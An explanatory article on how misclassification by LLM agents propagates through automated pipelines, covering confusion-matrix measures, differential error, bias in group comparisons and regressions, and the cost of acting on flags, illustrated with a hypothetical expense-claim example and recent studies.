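# How misclassification by AI agents propagates through automated decision pipelines

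## What an agent-fed pipeline is and how labelling error is measured

Misclassification means putting an item in the wrong category, such as placing a legitimate expense claim among the ineligible ones or an urgent complaint among the routine enquiries. In the past few years organisations have moved much of this sorting from clerks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and other software often acts on the result before anyone rereads the document. An agent is a language model that reads an item, possibly using tools such as a database search, and returns an output that a later step uses. The category it assigns is a label. An agent-fed pipeline is a chain of automated steps in which at least one step works from an agent's labels. Because one model may read many thousands of items and tends to misread the same kinds of item each time, its errors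 can affect every total, comparison and decision based on the labels.

### From receipt to payment

At a hypothetical company that receives 10,000 expense claims a year, an employee uploads a hotel receipt with a line of explanation. An AI agent reads both alongside the travel policy and fills in a short form with an amount, a date, and a field called "ineligible" that can hold only yes or no. The form is a structured output, an answer in fixed fields that software can read without interpretation. A rule then checks the "ineligible" field without access to the receipt. If the value is "no", the claim joins the next payment run, and if it is "yes", the software holds the money and notifies the employee.

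The company is invented, but similar products exist. Ramp sells an agent that approves expenses that are clearly within policy and passes exceptions to people. Microsoft planned a public preview of its Expense Agent for May 2026.

A similar pipeline ran in Portugal, where householders claimed money back for energy-saving work on their homes. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte et al., 2025) describes about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven supporting documents each. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the invoice value, the buyer's name and similar details from the documents, and software compared them with what the applicant had typed into the form. The reviewer's checklist showed "No Verification Needed" if the two matched and "Manual Check" if they differed, for example €1,254 against €1,323. Reviewers kept the final decision, but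 on 200 test samples the labels allowed them to skip about 76% of the field checks, and no person checks the model's reading of a skipped field.

Structured output guarantees only the format of an answer. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines an invoice workflow from n8n, a platform on which users connect online services. A Claude model extracts the fields from each invoice. Code then strips stray formatting, normalises the numbers, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records, and ambiguous cases go to a person. These checks catch malformed and inconsistent answers, but they miss a wrong amount that is correctly formatted and doesn't conflict with existing records.

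### What the category leaves out

A label leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) asked a small Llama model to score how specific a student's study goal was, from 0 to 2. When allowed to answer freely, the model wrote five numbered observations, some suggesting the goal was specific and others that it was not (the student named the reading to catch up on, but set no target for how much to do), and then gave a score of 1. Structured output puts the score in its own field. Fang and colleagues keep the reasoning in a second field, which helps a person review a disputed case, but a rule that branches on the score does not use it.

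The label also omits the agent's uncertainty. Repeated runs of the same model with the same instructions can return conflicting labels, unless the operator sets the model's sampling randomness to zero. For this reason, *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) treats such a classifier as a noisy measurement instrument. A claim that the agent would flag in six runs out of ten gets the same "yes" as a claim that it would flag every time. The label omits context as well. If the hotel cost more than the limit because a conference had filled every cheaper room, and the employee wrote this in the note, a clerk who later sees only the "yes" cannot know it.

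Some of the loss happens before there is a label. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts. Only four explained how they turned the model's free text into a category or number. One paper discarded posts that had triggered a content filter. Another repeated its request until the model produced a number, and the finished data doesn't show which numbers took several requests.

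Models also return labels outside the list they are given. *TRACER* (Rida, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort users' messages into 150 permitted intents, and the model returned seven labels that were not among them. A field that accepts only the permitted values prevents this, but a message that fits none of the categories still has to go into one.

### Present use and older practice

Nobody seems to have counted agent-fed pipelines directly, but partial counts from 2026 point to wide and growing use. Tang and colleagues studied 6,003 public n8n workflows that include a language model, and found that the main task was extracting information in 18.3% and classification in 9.7%. In 68%, the model's output could reach an outside action, such as an email or a database entry, without human approval; only 2.8% had an approval step. These workflows are shared templates, so they show what people design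 rather than what they run. In the social science papers, Desai and colleagues identified 50 measurement tasks, 47 of which involved annotating or coding data. Official counts cover all kinds of AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 3,611 federal uses in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. One agency's list, USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), includes prioritising and categorising incoming email. In the EU, 11.8% of enterprises used AI to analyse written language in 2025, and no other use grew faster, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. But *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found in a survey that 92.5% of deployed agents served people rather than other software, which gives someone a chance to notice a mistake.

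Other fields dealt with labelling error long before language models existed. A screening test for a disease misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people, so the share who test positive can differ from the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to labels from language models. Most of the vocabulary for measuring an agent's errors also comes from diagnostic testing. Survey researchers have long employed coders to sort open-ended answers into preset categories. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which Google's Gemini does this job without task-specific training. Content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, speeches and other texts, contributed the written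 codebook and much of the work on whether two coders agree.

### Counting right and wrong labels

Labelling errors are counted against a gold label, which is the label that people treat as true, usually because experts assigned it carefully and by written rules. Gold labels can also be wrong, and they presuppose that someone has defined the category. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the category. In one, they asked the model whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive". When an agent and an expert disagree in a case like that, the disagreement may only reflect different definitions of the word.

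Suppose now that the company's auditors know the truth about all 10,000 claims, and that 1,000 are ineligible. The confusion matrix is the table of how often each true category receives each label:

| | Agent's label: ineligible | Agent's label: eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly ineligible** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Truly eligible** | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

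The agent catches 900 ineligible claims and misses 100. It also flags 450 claims that the company ought to pay. With "ineligible" as the positive category, the usual measures follow from these four counts:

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true positives that the agent labels positive | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | Share of true negatives that the agent labels negative | 8,550 / 9,000 = 0.95 |
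| Precision | Share of positive labels that are correct | 900 / 1,350 = 66.7% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are correct | 9,450 / 10,000 = 94.5% |
| Prevalence | True share of positives | 1,000 / 10,000 = 10% |
| Apparent rate | Share that the agent labels positive | 1,350 / 10,000 = 13.5% |
| J | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.85 |

The same agent, labelling the same claims, has an accuracy of 94.5% and a precision of 66.7%. Accuracy measures how often the agent is right overall. Precision matters more to an employee whose claim has been flagged, because one flag in three is a mistake. High accuracy is also easy to reach when one category is much larger than the other. A program that called every claim eligible would be 90% accurate without reading any of them. Its J would be 0, the value for a useless labeller, because its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. A perfect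 labeller has a J of 1.

Pipelines differ in which category they count as positive, so anyone comparing error rates from two pipelines must first check which convention each one uses. Marques and colleagues tried to minimise false negatives because these added to the reviewers' manual work. In their system a positive is evidently a match between document and form, so a false negative is a correct entry that goes to a person for checking. In the expense example, the corresponding mistake is holding up a valid claim, and it counts as a false positive.

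With more than two categories, the table has more rows and columns, and it shows which categories the wrong labels fell into. Fang and colleagues print the scores for ten student conversations from an early version of their prompt. The model agreed with the experts on three. It gave a 1 to both conversations that the experts scored 0, and a 2 to five of the six that they scored 1. A researcher could tell from the 30% accuracy that the prompt was poor, but the table also shows that every error was one point too high, which is much more useful for repairing the prompt.

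In practice nobody has gold labels for every item, so the rates come from a sample. The sensitivity estimate depends only on the truly positive items in that sample, and there may be very few. Desai and colleagues mention a gold sample of 50 posts out of 68,000. Fifty claims drawn at random from the company's 10,000 would include about five ineligible ones, and each one the agent missed would lower the estimated sensitivity by about twenty percentage points.

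### The apparent rate and the true rate

The company's finance director, who sees only the labels, would conclude that 13.5% of claims are ineligible. The true figure is 10%. The gap follows from an identity with two terms, one for the positives that the agent catches and one for the negatives that it flags by mistake:

apparent rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

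In the example this is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135. Chen and colleagues also give the identity in a rearranged form that makes its behaviour easier to see:

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence

The apparent rate would therefore be 5% even if every claim were sound. Each percentage point of truly ineligible claims raises it by 0.85 of a point. If J were 0, the apparent rate would stay the same however many ineligible claims employees submitted.

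The two kinds of mistake partly cancel in the total. With 450 wrong flags and 100 misses, the agent flags 350 more claims than are actually ineligible, or 3.5% of the 10,000. The mistakes cancel completely only when they are equal in number, which for this agent happens at a prevalence of one third. The apparent rate would then be correct, even though about 667 of the 10,000 claims would be mislabelled. At higher prevalence, the agent flags too few claims overall.

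The 9.7% figure for classification workflows on n8n is also an apparent rate. Tang and colleagues had a DeepSeek model assign each workflow its main task, and the model agreed with their own labels in 192 of 200 cases. That accuracy is high, but working out how far the true share lies from 9.7%, and in which direction, would require the model's sensitivity and specificity for the classification category.

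### What rarity does to precision

Precision depends on the agent and also on how common the positives are. Here is the same agent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on four batches of 10,000 claims:

| Prevalence | Ineligible claims caught | Eligible claims flagged | Precision | Apparent rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 13.5% | 94.5% |
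| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 5.1% | 95.0% |

At a prevalence of 1%, about 85 flags in 100 are wrong, although the agent itself has not changed. There are 99 eligible claims for every ineligible one, so the 5% of eligible claims that are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of ineligible claims that are correctly flagged. Accuracy rises slightly as prevalence falls, so a team that tracks only accuracy would not notice the problem.

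Odds make the arithmetic quicker. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is ineligible by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which for this agent is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. At 10% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:1, so two in three flags are correct. At 1% prevalence, it raises them from 1:99 to 18:99, so only about 15% of flags are correct.

These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. They may not, for instance if the ineligible claims that remain after a crackdown are the well-disguised ones. But the calculation does show that specificity affects precision much more than sensitivity does when positives are rare. At 1% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 0.90 to 1 would increase precision only from 15.4% to 16.8%. Restoring precision to two correct flags in three would require a specificity of about 0.995, which means 45 wrong flags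 among the 9,900 eligible claims instead of the current 495.

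## Random, systematic and differential errors

An agent with an overall specificity of 0.95 may do much better on some kinds of claim than on others. In a comparison of two groups, this unevenness can matter more than the average. Random error follows no pattern, as though every label had the same small chance of being wrong. Systematic error tends in one direction or recurs on the same kind of item, such as receipts in a foreign currency. Differential error occurs at different rates in the groups or conditions being compared, so whether an error is differential depends on the question. Misread foreign receipts distort a comparison between sales staff, who travel abroad, and office staff, who don't, but not a comparison between March and June if both months have the same share of foreign receipts.

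### Errors without a pattern

Random errors in amounts tend to cancel. If the agent misreads hotel bills by a few euros, upwards as often as downwards, the average over 10,000 claims will be almost exactly right. Random errors in yes-or-no labels don't tend to cancel, because an ineligible claim can only be mislabelled as eligible, and an eligible claim only as ineligible. Suppose that a software fault flips 5% of an otherwise perfect agent's labels at random. It mislabels 50 of the 1,000 ineligible claims and 450 of the 9,000 eligible ones, so the apparent rate of ineligible claims is 14% when the true rate is 10%. The fault flips both kinds of label at the same rate, but there are nine times as many eligible claims.

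Noise also affects comparisons. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* distinguishes noise, which pulls an estimated association towards zero, from an imbalance between false positives and false negatives, which pushes an estimate in one direction. The same set of labels can have both problems.

For a difference between two groups, the shrinkage has a simple formula. The apparent rate in each group is (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence. If the agent has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the first term drops out on subtraction:

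apparent rate in A − apparent rate in B = J × (true rate in A − true rate in B)

If 15% of claims in one department and 5% in another are truly ineligible, the agent, with a J of 0.85, labels 17.75% and 9.25% as ineligible, a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10. The department with the higher true rate still has the higher measured rate, as it will whenever J is above zero. The ratio is distorted much more than the difference because the wrong flags add to both rates. The first department's true rate is three times the second's, but its measured rate is only 1.9 times as high. The smaller gap is also harder to detect, and with these figures the company would need about 80% more claims to establish it as firmly as it could with perfect labels.

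### Error rates that differ between groups

Suppose half of the company's 10,000 claims come from office staff and half from sales staff. In each group, 10% of claims are truly ineligible, and the agent catches 90% of those. But its specificity is 0.98 for office staff and 0.92 for sales staff, perhaps because of the foreign receipts.

| | Office staff | Sales staff | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
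| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly ineligible | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ineligible claims caught | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Eligible claims flagged | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| **True rate** | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Apparent rate** | **10.8%** | **16.2%** | **13.5%** |
| Precision | 83.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 91.8% | 94.5% |

The sales staff appear to file 50% more ineligible claims than their colleagues, but the agent's errors account for the entire difference. An auditor who pooled all the claims would not detect the problem, because the last column gives the same confusion matrix as before, with an accuracy of 94.5%. To detect it, the auditor would have to calculate the error rates separately for each group.

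The same agent can also hide a real gap or turn it round. Its apparent rate is 2% + 0.88 × the true rate for office staff, and 8% + 0.82 × the true rate for sales staff. Suppose the true rate among sales staff stays at 10% while the office staff's rate varies:

| True rate, office | True rate, sales | Apparent rate, office | Apparent rate, sales | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10.8% | 16.2% | Appears from nothing |
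| 13% | 10% | 13.4% | 16.2% | Changes sign |
| 16.1% | 10% | 16.2% | 16.2% | Vanishes |

Errors that average to zero can still bias an estimate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which a language model supplies a score that researchers then regress on political affiliation. The sample is split evenly between two camps. The model scores one camp too high by δ/2 and the other too low by δ/2, so its average error is zero. The estimated difference between the camps shifts by the covariance of affiliation and error (δ/4) divided by the variance of affiliation (1/4), which equals δ, the full distance between the two errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also warns that a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate arbitrarily if its errors correlate with the variables under study.

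Error rates do not always differ in this way. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's labels differed from people's own labels more often in some demographic groups than in others. None of the 21 tests remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In one of the three datasets, though, the model's error rate was 0.38 for Black evaluators and between 0.23 and 0.30 for other ethnic groups, a wider gap than the specificity gap in the expense example. Neither result necessarily applies to other data, so a team has to check its own groups.

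### More claims, narrower interval, same mistake

Analysts usually report an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that allows for the luck of the draw in sampling. The interval shrinks as the sample grows. It makes no allowance for wrong labels, so it closes in on the apparent gap of 5.4 points and not on the true gap of zero. If samples of different sizes all happened to show the rates above, the intervals would be as follows:

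| Claims per group | Apparent gap | 95% interval | Contains the true gap of 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.4 points | −8.0 to 18.8 | Yes |
| 500 | 5.4 points | 1.2 to 9.6 | No |
| 5,000 | 5.4 points | 4.1 to 6.7 | No |
| 500,000 | 5.4 points | 5.3 to 5.5 | No |

A careful analyst with 50 claims per group would correctly conclude that the data showed no clear difference between the groups, but with half a million per group would be almost certain of a difference that doesn't exist. Cheap labels make this false certainty more likely because they make large samples easy to get.

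### Three simulated annotators

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, used a simulation to show that a less accurate labeller can do less damage than a more accurate one. They simulated a study of a new antibiotic with 10,000 patients, half of them on the drug. The label records whether a patient's notes mention an adverse reaction. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, and the simulation's settings imply that roughly 50% of patients on the drug and 30% of the others have a reaction.

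Annotator 1 flips 15% of labels at random. Annotator 2 misses 25% of the reactions among patients on the drug but only 1% of those in the comparison group. Annotator 3 misses 3% of the reactions among patients on the drug and 30% of those in the comparison group. The reaction rates in this table follow from those settings, and the last column gives the published estimates.

| | Accuracy | Reactions on the drug | Reactions in the comparison group | Estimated effect |
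|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | 50% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Annotator 1, random error | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Annotator 2, misses more on the drug | 93.6% | about 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Annotator 3, misses more off the drug | 93.8% | about 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

The random errors shrink the estimated effect, as the formula with J predicts. J is 0.70 here, so the gap between the two reaction rates shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the estimate on the log-odds scale shrinks a little more. Annotator 2 makes the drug look much safer than it is, and Annotator 3 makes it look more dangerous. Annotator 3's estimate is off by 0.43, only slightly more than Annotator 1's, which is off by 0.38. But a researcher who knows that errors are random also knows that the true effect is probably larger than the estimate, whereas accuracies of 93.6% and 93.8% don't show the direction of the error.

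Yang and Wang chose those error patterns to illustrate the point, so the simulation cannot show how often real models behave this way. Their other evidence starts with two public tests of reasoning and knowledge, MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Models with more than 60% accuracy still gave different answers to 16–38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of the GPQA questions. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore be wrong about different questions. The prompts were fixed and the models ran without sampling randomness, so the differences are stable properties of each model rather than noise.

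### Two published studies with the labels replaced

To test how such tendencies affect research findings, Yang and Wang relabelled the data from two published studies, using eight models for each, and kept the rest of each analysis unchanged. The models all came from Hugging Face, a public repository, and ranged in size from Olmo-3-7B to Gpt-oss-120B. They did not include the flagship commercial systems.

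One study was a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Based on trained people's scores of the pupils' argumentative essays, the programme's effect size for social studies essays was 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect was always positive and statistically significant, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. For science essays it ranged from 0.11 to 0.22. A school board weighing the cost of the programme might well decide differently depending on which model scored the essays.

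Random noise could explain why all eight estimates fell below 0.44 if the effect size is measured in standard deviations, because noise increases the spread of the scores. But if noise were the only error, the models whose scores correlated best with the human scores would have come closest to the original result. Gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, but produced a modest effect, while Gemma-3-27B had a correlation of 0.65 and produced the largest effect. Some models must therefore have treated the two groups of essays differently, relative to the human raters.

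The second study, by Rozenas and Stukal, concerned economic news on Russian state television. They had found that reports linked Russian officials with good news more often than with bad, a difference of about 0.24 in probability. Some models reproduced the finding, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it, so that officials appeared to be blamed for bad news more often than credited for good. Pairs of labellers disagreed on between 29% and 66% of the news fragments.

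That level of disagreement makes it hard to say who was wrong. The original labels came from crowd workers, and whether a report attributes good news to officials often has to be inferred. The reanalysis shows that the finding depends on the labeller, but not whether the crowd workers or Gemma labelled the reports correctly.

### How often the conclusion changes

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling by models leads to wrong conclusions, using 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, 18 models and 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compares two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researchers tested every hypothesis with human labels, then with the labels each model produced under each of five to seven prompts. They counted a conclusion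 as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, no significant difference where the human labels showed one, or a significant difference in the opposite direction.

For the best models the error rate was about 31%, and for the smallest, with around one billion parameters, about 50%. The figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Here is how it breaks down for the best and worst models, next to labels drawn at random:

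| | False finding, where there is no difference | Missed finding, where there is one | Wrong direction, where there is one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column is the most informative about the kind of error. Errors that affect both groups equally cannot create a gap between them. Random labels produced a false finding 8% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-4o. A rate that high suggests errors that differ between the groups, though some of those cases may be weak but real differences that the human labels narrowly missed. Baumann and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. They found that, for several models and tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than random errors would have at the same level of labelling performance.

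Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was usually inaccurate. Estimates based on GPT-4o's labels differed from those based on human labels by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% were within 10% of the human-label estimates.

Some of the 31% is less alarming than it sounds, because a tiny change can move a p-value from 0.049 to 0.051, and a result counts as significant only below 0.05. The risk of a wrong conclusion reached nearly 70% close to that threshold, but it stayed substantial far from it. The reference conclusions also rest on human labels, which contain errors of their own, although the researchers discarded texts on which their annotators disagreed.

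Baumann and colleagues then looked for warning signs. They fitted a regression to predict which combinations of hypothesis, model and prompt would go wrong, and it explained only 15% of the variation. Within that 15%:

| Predictor | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the test found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The labelling task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
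| Labelling performance (F1, which combines precision and sensitivity) | 7.7% |
| The model | 2.5% |
| Prompt style and detail | about 0.1% |

Better labelling lowered the risk, but not reliably. On one task about essays, labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk depended more on the task than on the model. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. Agreement among human annotators did not predict the risk. The prompt had little effect on average. In a similar exercise, Yang (2025) also found that adding a few labelled examples to the prompt brought only marginal gains.

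A prompt that makes little difference on average can still change a particular result, which someone who wants a certain answer can exploit. Among hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a true effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. With 18 models and at least five prompts, there are 90 or more attempts per hypothesis, so high rates are not very surprising. But with only the seven best models, it was still possible to produce a false effect in 69.7% of cases and hide a true one in 68.1%. A reader who sees only the chosen model and prompt, both reasonable choices, cannot tell whether they were picked for their result. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a configuration in advance and report every one they tried.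 They also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk.

### Would newer models do better?

The 18 models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All are now well behind the best available, so the 31% figure applies to an older generation. According to published notes on Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025), who relabelled 14 political science studies with 15 models, conclusions changed at a similar rate, 37% of the time. That study also used 2025 models, and nobody seems to have repeated either test with the models of late 2026.

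Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and labelled the same texts themselves without discussing them. All but the oldest model agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. Disagreement was concentrated on texts the researchers also disagreed about. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' average agreement with one researcher was about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed and 0.66 where they did not.

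This is good news about label quality, and it suggests that some apparent model error is ambiguity in the text or the instructions. But Nakamura and colleagues did not rerun the 14 studies' analyses with each model's labels, so the finding doesn't show that conclusions have become safe. Errors concentrated on ambiguous items are systematic, and they become differential when one group produces more ambiguous items than another. If sales staff write shorter and vaguer notes than office staff, a labeller as good as a careful human will still make more mistakes on the sales staff's claims. A stronger model makes fewer errors, and 31% is probably too high for the best current models, though by how much is unknown.

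### When the label is the cause and not the outcome

In all these examples, the label is the outcome being compared between groups. Analysts often want to use it as a possible cause instead. The company might ask whether employees are more likely to leave within a year after filing an ineligible claim. It would then compare employees whose claims were flagged with those whose claims were not, and misclassified claims would put some employees in the wrong group.

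Suppose that 30% of truly ineligible claims and 10% of eligible ones come from employees who leave, a difference of 20 points, and that the agent's errors have nothing to do with leaving. Of the 1,350 flagged claims, a third are really eligible, so the leaving rate among them is 23.3%. Among the unflagged claims it is 10.2%. The difference has shrunk to 13.1 points, or 66% of its true size, although J is 0.85. The shrinkage factor is now:

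share of positive labels that are correct + share of negative labels that are correct − 1

For this agent, the factor is 0.667 + 0.988 − 1 = 0.655. It depends on prevalence because precision does. If only 1% of claims were ineligible, the factor would fall to 0.15 and the 20-point difference would appear as about 3 points. If the label were the outcome, the same agent would preserve 85% of a difference, however rare the positives were.

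When the label is a cause, differential error instead means error that depends on the outcome. For example, an agent might see in the staff directory who has resigned and flag those people's claims more readily. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 claims come from leavers, and 10% of claims are ineligible among both leavers and stayers, so there is no true association. If the agent's specificity is 0.80 for leavers and 0.9875 for stayers, its overall confusion matrix is the same as before, but leavers account for 40% of the flagged claims and 17% of the unflagged ones. An analyst would conclude that ineligible claims are associated with resignation, when the association arose because the agent used resignation to label the claims.

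*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) illustrates both uses of a label with real data. The study dates from before language models did much of this labelling, and its classifier was Perspective, Jigsaw's tool for detecting toxic comments. Perspective was 92% accurate on 448,000 news-site comments that people had also labelled. But it was more likely to wrongly mark a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity, although the correlation was only 0.12.

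That was enough for the classifier's labels to cause a missed finding in one analysis and a false finding in another. When toxicity was treated as a possible cause, the labels hid a direct relationship between the number of likes a comment received and whether it disclosed the writer's identity. When toxicity was the outcome, they produced a small negative effect of likes that the human labels did not support.

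TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran simulations in which the true effect was known. When the explanatory variable was a label with 72% accuracy and random errors, the estimated effect was much smaller than the true one. When the errors also depended on the outcome, the estimate had the wrong sign, even though the label was slightly more accurate, at 74%. When the label was the outcome, random errors again biased the estimate, and errors correlated with an explanatory variable biased it badly.

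These results contradict the common belief that labelling errors can only make a study too cautious. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that this belief holds for random errors in an ordinary regression with one explanatory variable. With several variables, or in a logistic model, even random errors can push an estimate away from zero. Mislabelling one explanatory variable also biases the estimates for others that are measured correctly. If the company compares resignations between departments while controlling for ineligible claims, bad labels make that control incomplete, and some of the claims' effect is attributed to the department.

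### Categories that leak into each other

When a pipeline counts several categories at once, errors can link the counts. Suppose an agent files one meal in ten under client entertainment. A department that submits 100 extra meals will also seem to submit ten extra client entertainment expenses. The recorded counts for the two categories will then rise and fall together across departments, even if the true counts are unrelated. Confusion between the categories therefore creates an association, whereas random noise would weaken an existing one.

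The clearest measurements of this effect come from research on how children learn to talk. Infants wear a recorder all day, and software attributes each stretch of speech to the child wearing it, another child, a woman or a man. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) compares two such programs, the commercial standard LENA and the open-source Voice Type Classifier (VTC), with human annotations of 6,638 fifteen-second clips. Neither program is a language model, but the arithmetic of misclassification is the same for any labeller.

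In the human annotations, how much the recorded child vocalised in a clip had no detectable relation to how much other children did (correlation −0.01). The correlation was 0.39 in VTC's labels and 0.07 in LENA's. Both programs often mistake one child for another, so when a brother shouts, they attribute some of his shouts to the recorded child and both counts rise. Inflated correlations appeared mainly between the speakers that the programs confuse most, and they were larger for VTC, which attributes more speech to the wrong person.

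The distortion also affects questions that parents and policymakers care about, such as whether children with siblings hear less speech from adults. If the software mistakes some of the siblings' speech for adult speech, it adds false adult speech in the homes that have siblings. Gautheron and colleagues examined this in 1,401 recordings of 217 children. LENA's raw labels showed a modest reduction in adult speech, while VTC's were consistent with no reduction. After the researchers modelled each program's misclassifications, both pointed to a reduction of about 20%. The raw labels also understated how much more speech children with siblings hear from other children. Children without siblings appeared to hear about 40% less of it before the adjustment and about 67% less after.

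The adjusted figures depend on the researchers' model of how the programs err. Results from both LENA and VTC showed that children talk more in recordings where adults talk more, but the estimated strength of the link differed between the two programs even after adjustment. Estimates of this kind are the most vulnerable to speech being assigned to the wrong speaker, because the child and adult counts come from the same labels. Even if each count correlates well with human counts of the same speaker, the correlation between the two can be false.

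## How a wrong label becomes a wrong decision

A distorted average misleads readers of the report, but no single claim depends on it. Once software or an official acts on each label, every mistake also affects someone. The expense agent's wrong flags and misses partly cancel out in the total, but missing one person's invalid claim doesn't make up for wrongly flagging another's valid one. If the company refuses every claim the agent flags, it leaves 450 valid claims unpaid and still pays 100 that it should have refused.

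An analyst can use error rates to correct the overall figure from an apparent 13.5% to the true 10%, but not to identify which 450 of the 1,350 flagged claims are sound.

The wrong flags are also spread unevenly across employees. If errors were random, an employee who files 20 valid claims a year would have a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag. But an agent that misreads the same kind of receipt every time will repeatedly flag some employees and not others.

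### When a flag justifies a refusal

Whether the company should refuse a flagged claim depends on how likely the flag is to be right and on what each mistake costs. For a flag picked at random, the chance that it is right is the agent's precision. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − precision) × cost of a wrongful refusal < precision × cost of a wrongful payment

or, rearranged,

cost of a wrongful refusal / cost of a wrongful payment < precision / (1 − precision)

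At a precision of 66.7%, the right-hand side is 2. Refusing flagged claims is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal costs less than twice as much as a wrongful payment. Suppose a wrongful payment costs €100 and a wrongful refusal costs €150 in lost money, time and goodwill, and a clerk can check a claim for €20:

| What the company does with the 1,350 flagged claims | Mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
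| Refuses them all | 450 valid claims refused | €67,500 |
| Pays them all | 900 ineligible claims paid | €90,000 |
| Has a clerk check them all | None, if the clerk is always right | €27,000 |

The same reasoning applies to the 8,650 claims that the agent passes. Of these, 100 are ineligible, so the odds that any one of them is sound are about 85 to 1. Refusing them would make sense only if a wrongful refusal cost less than about 1/85 as much as a wrongful payment. Without a clerk, the agent's labels are therefore useful only when the ratio of those two costs is between about 1/85 and 2. The company should refuse every claim if the ratio is lower and pay every claim if it is higher.

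The upper limit changes with prevalence because precision does. If only 1% of claims were ineligible, precision would be 15.4%, and refusing would be worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal did less than about a fifth as much harm as a wrongful payment.

The right decision depends a lot on whose costs are counted. The company bears the cost of a wrongful payment, while the employee bears most of the cost of a wrongful refusal. A finance department that counted only the €10 its own staff spend on an appeal would keep refusing flagged claims even at that prevalence, when most flags are wrong, because refusing would still be cheaper by its own figures.

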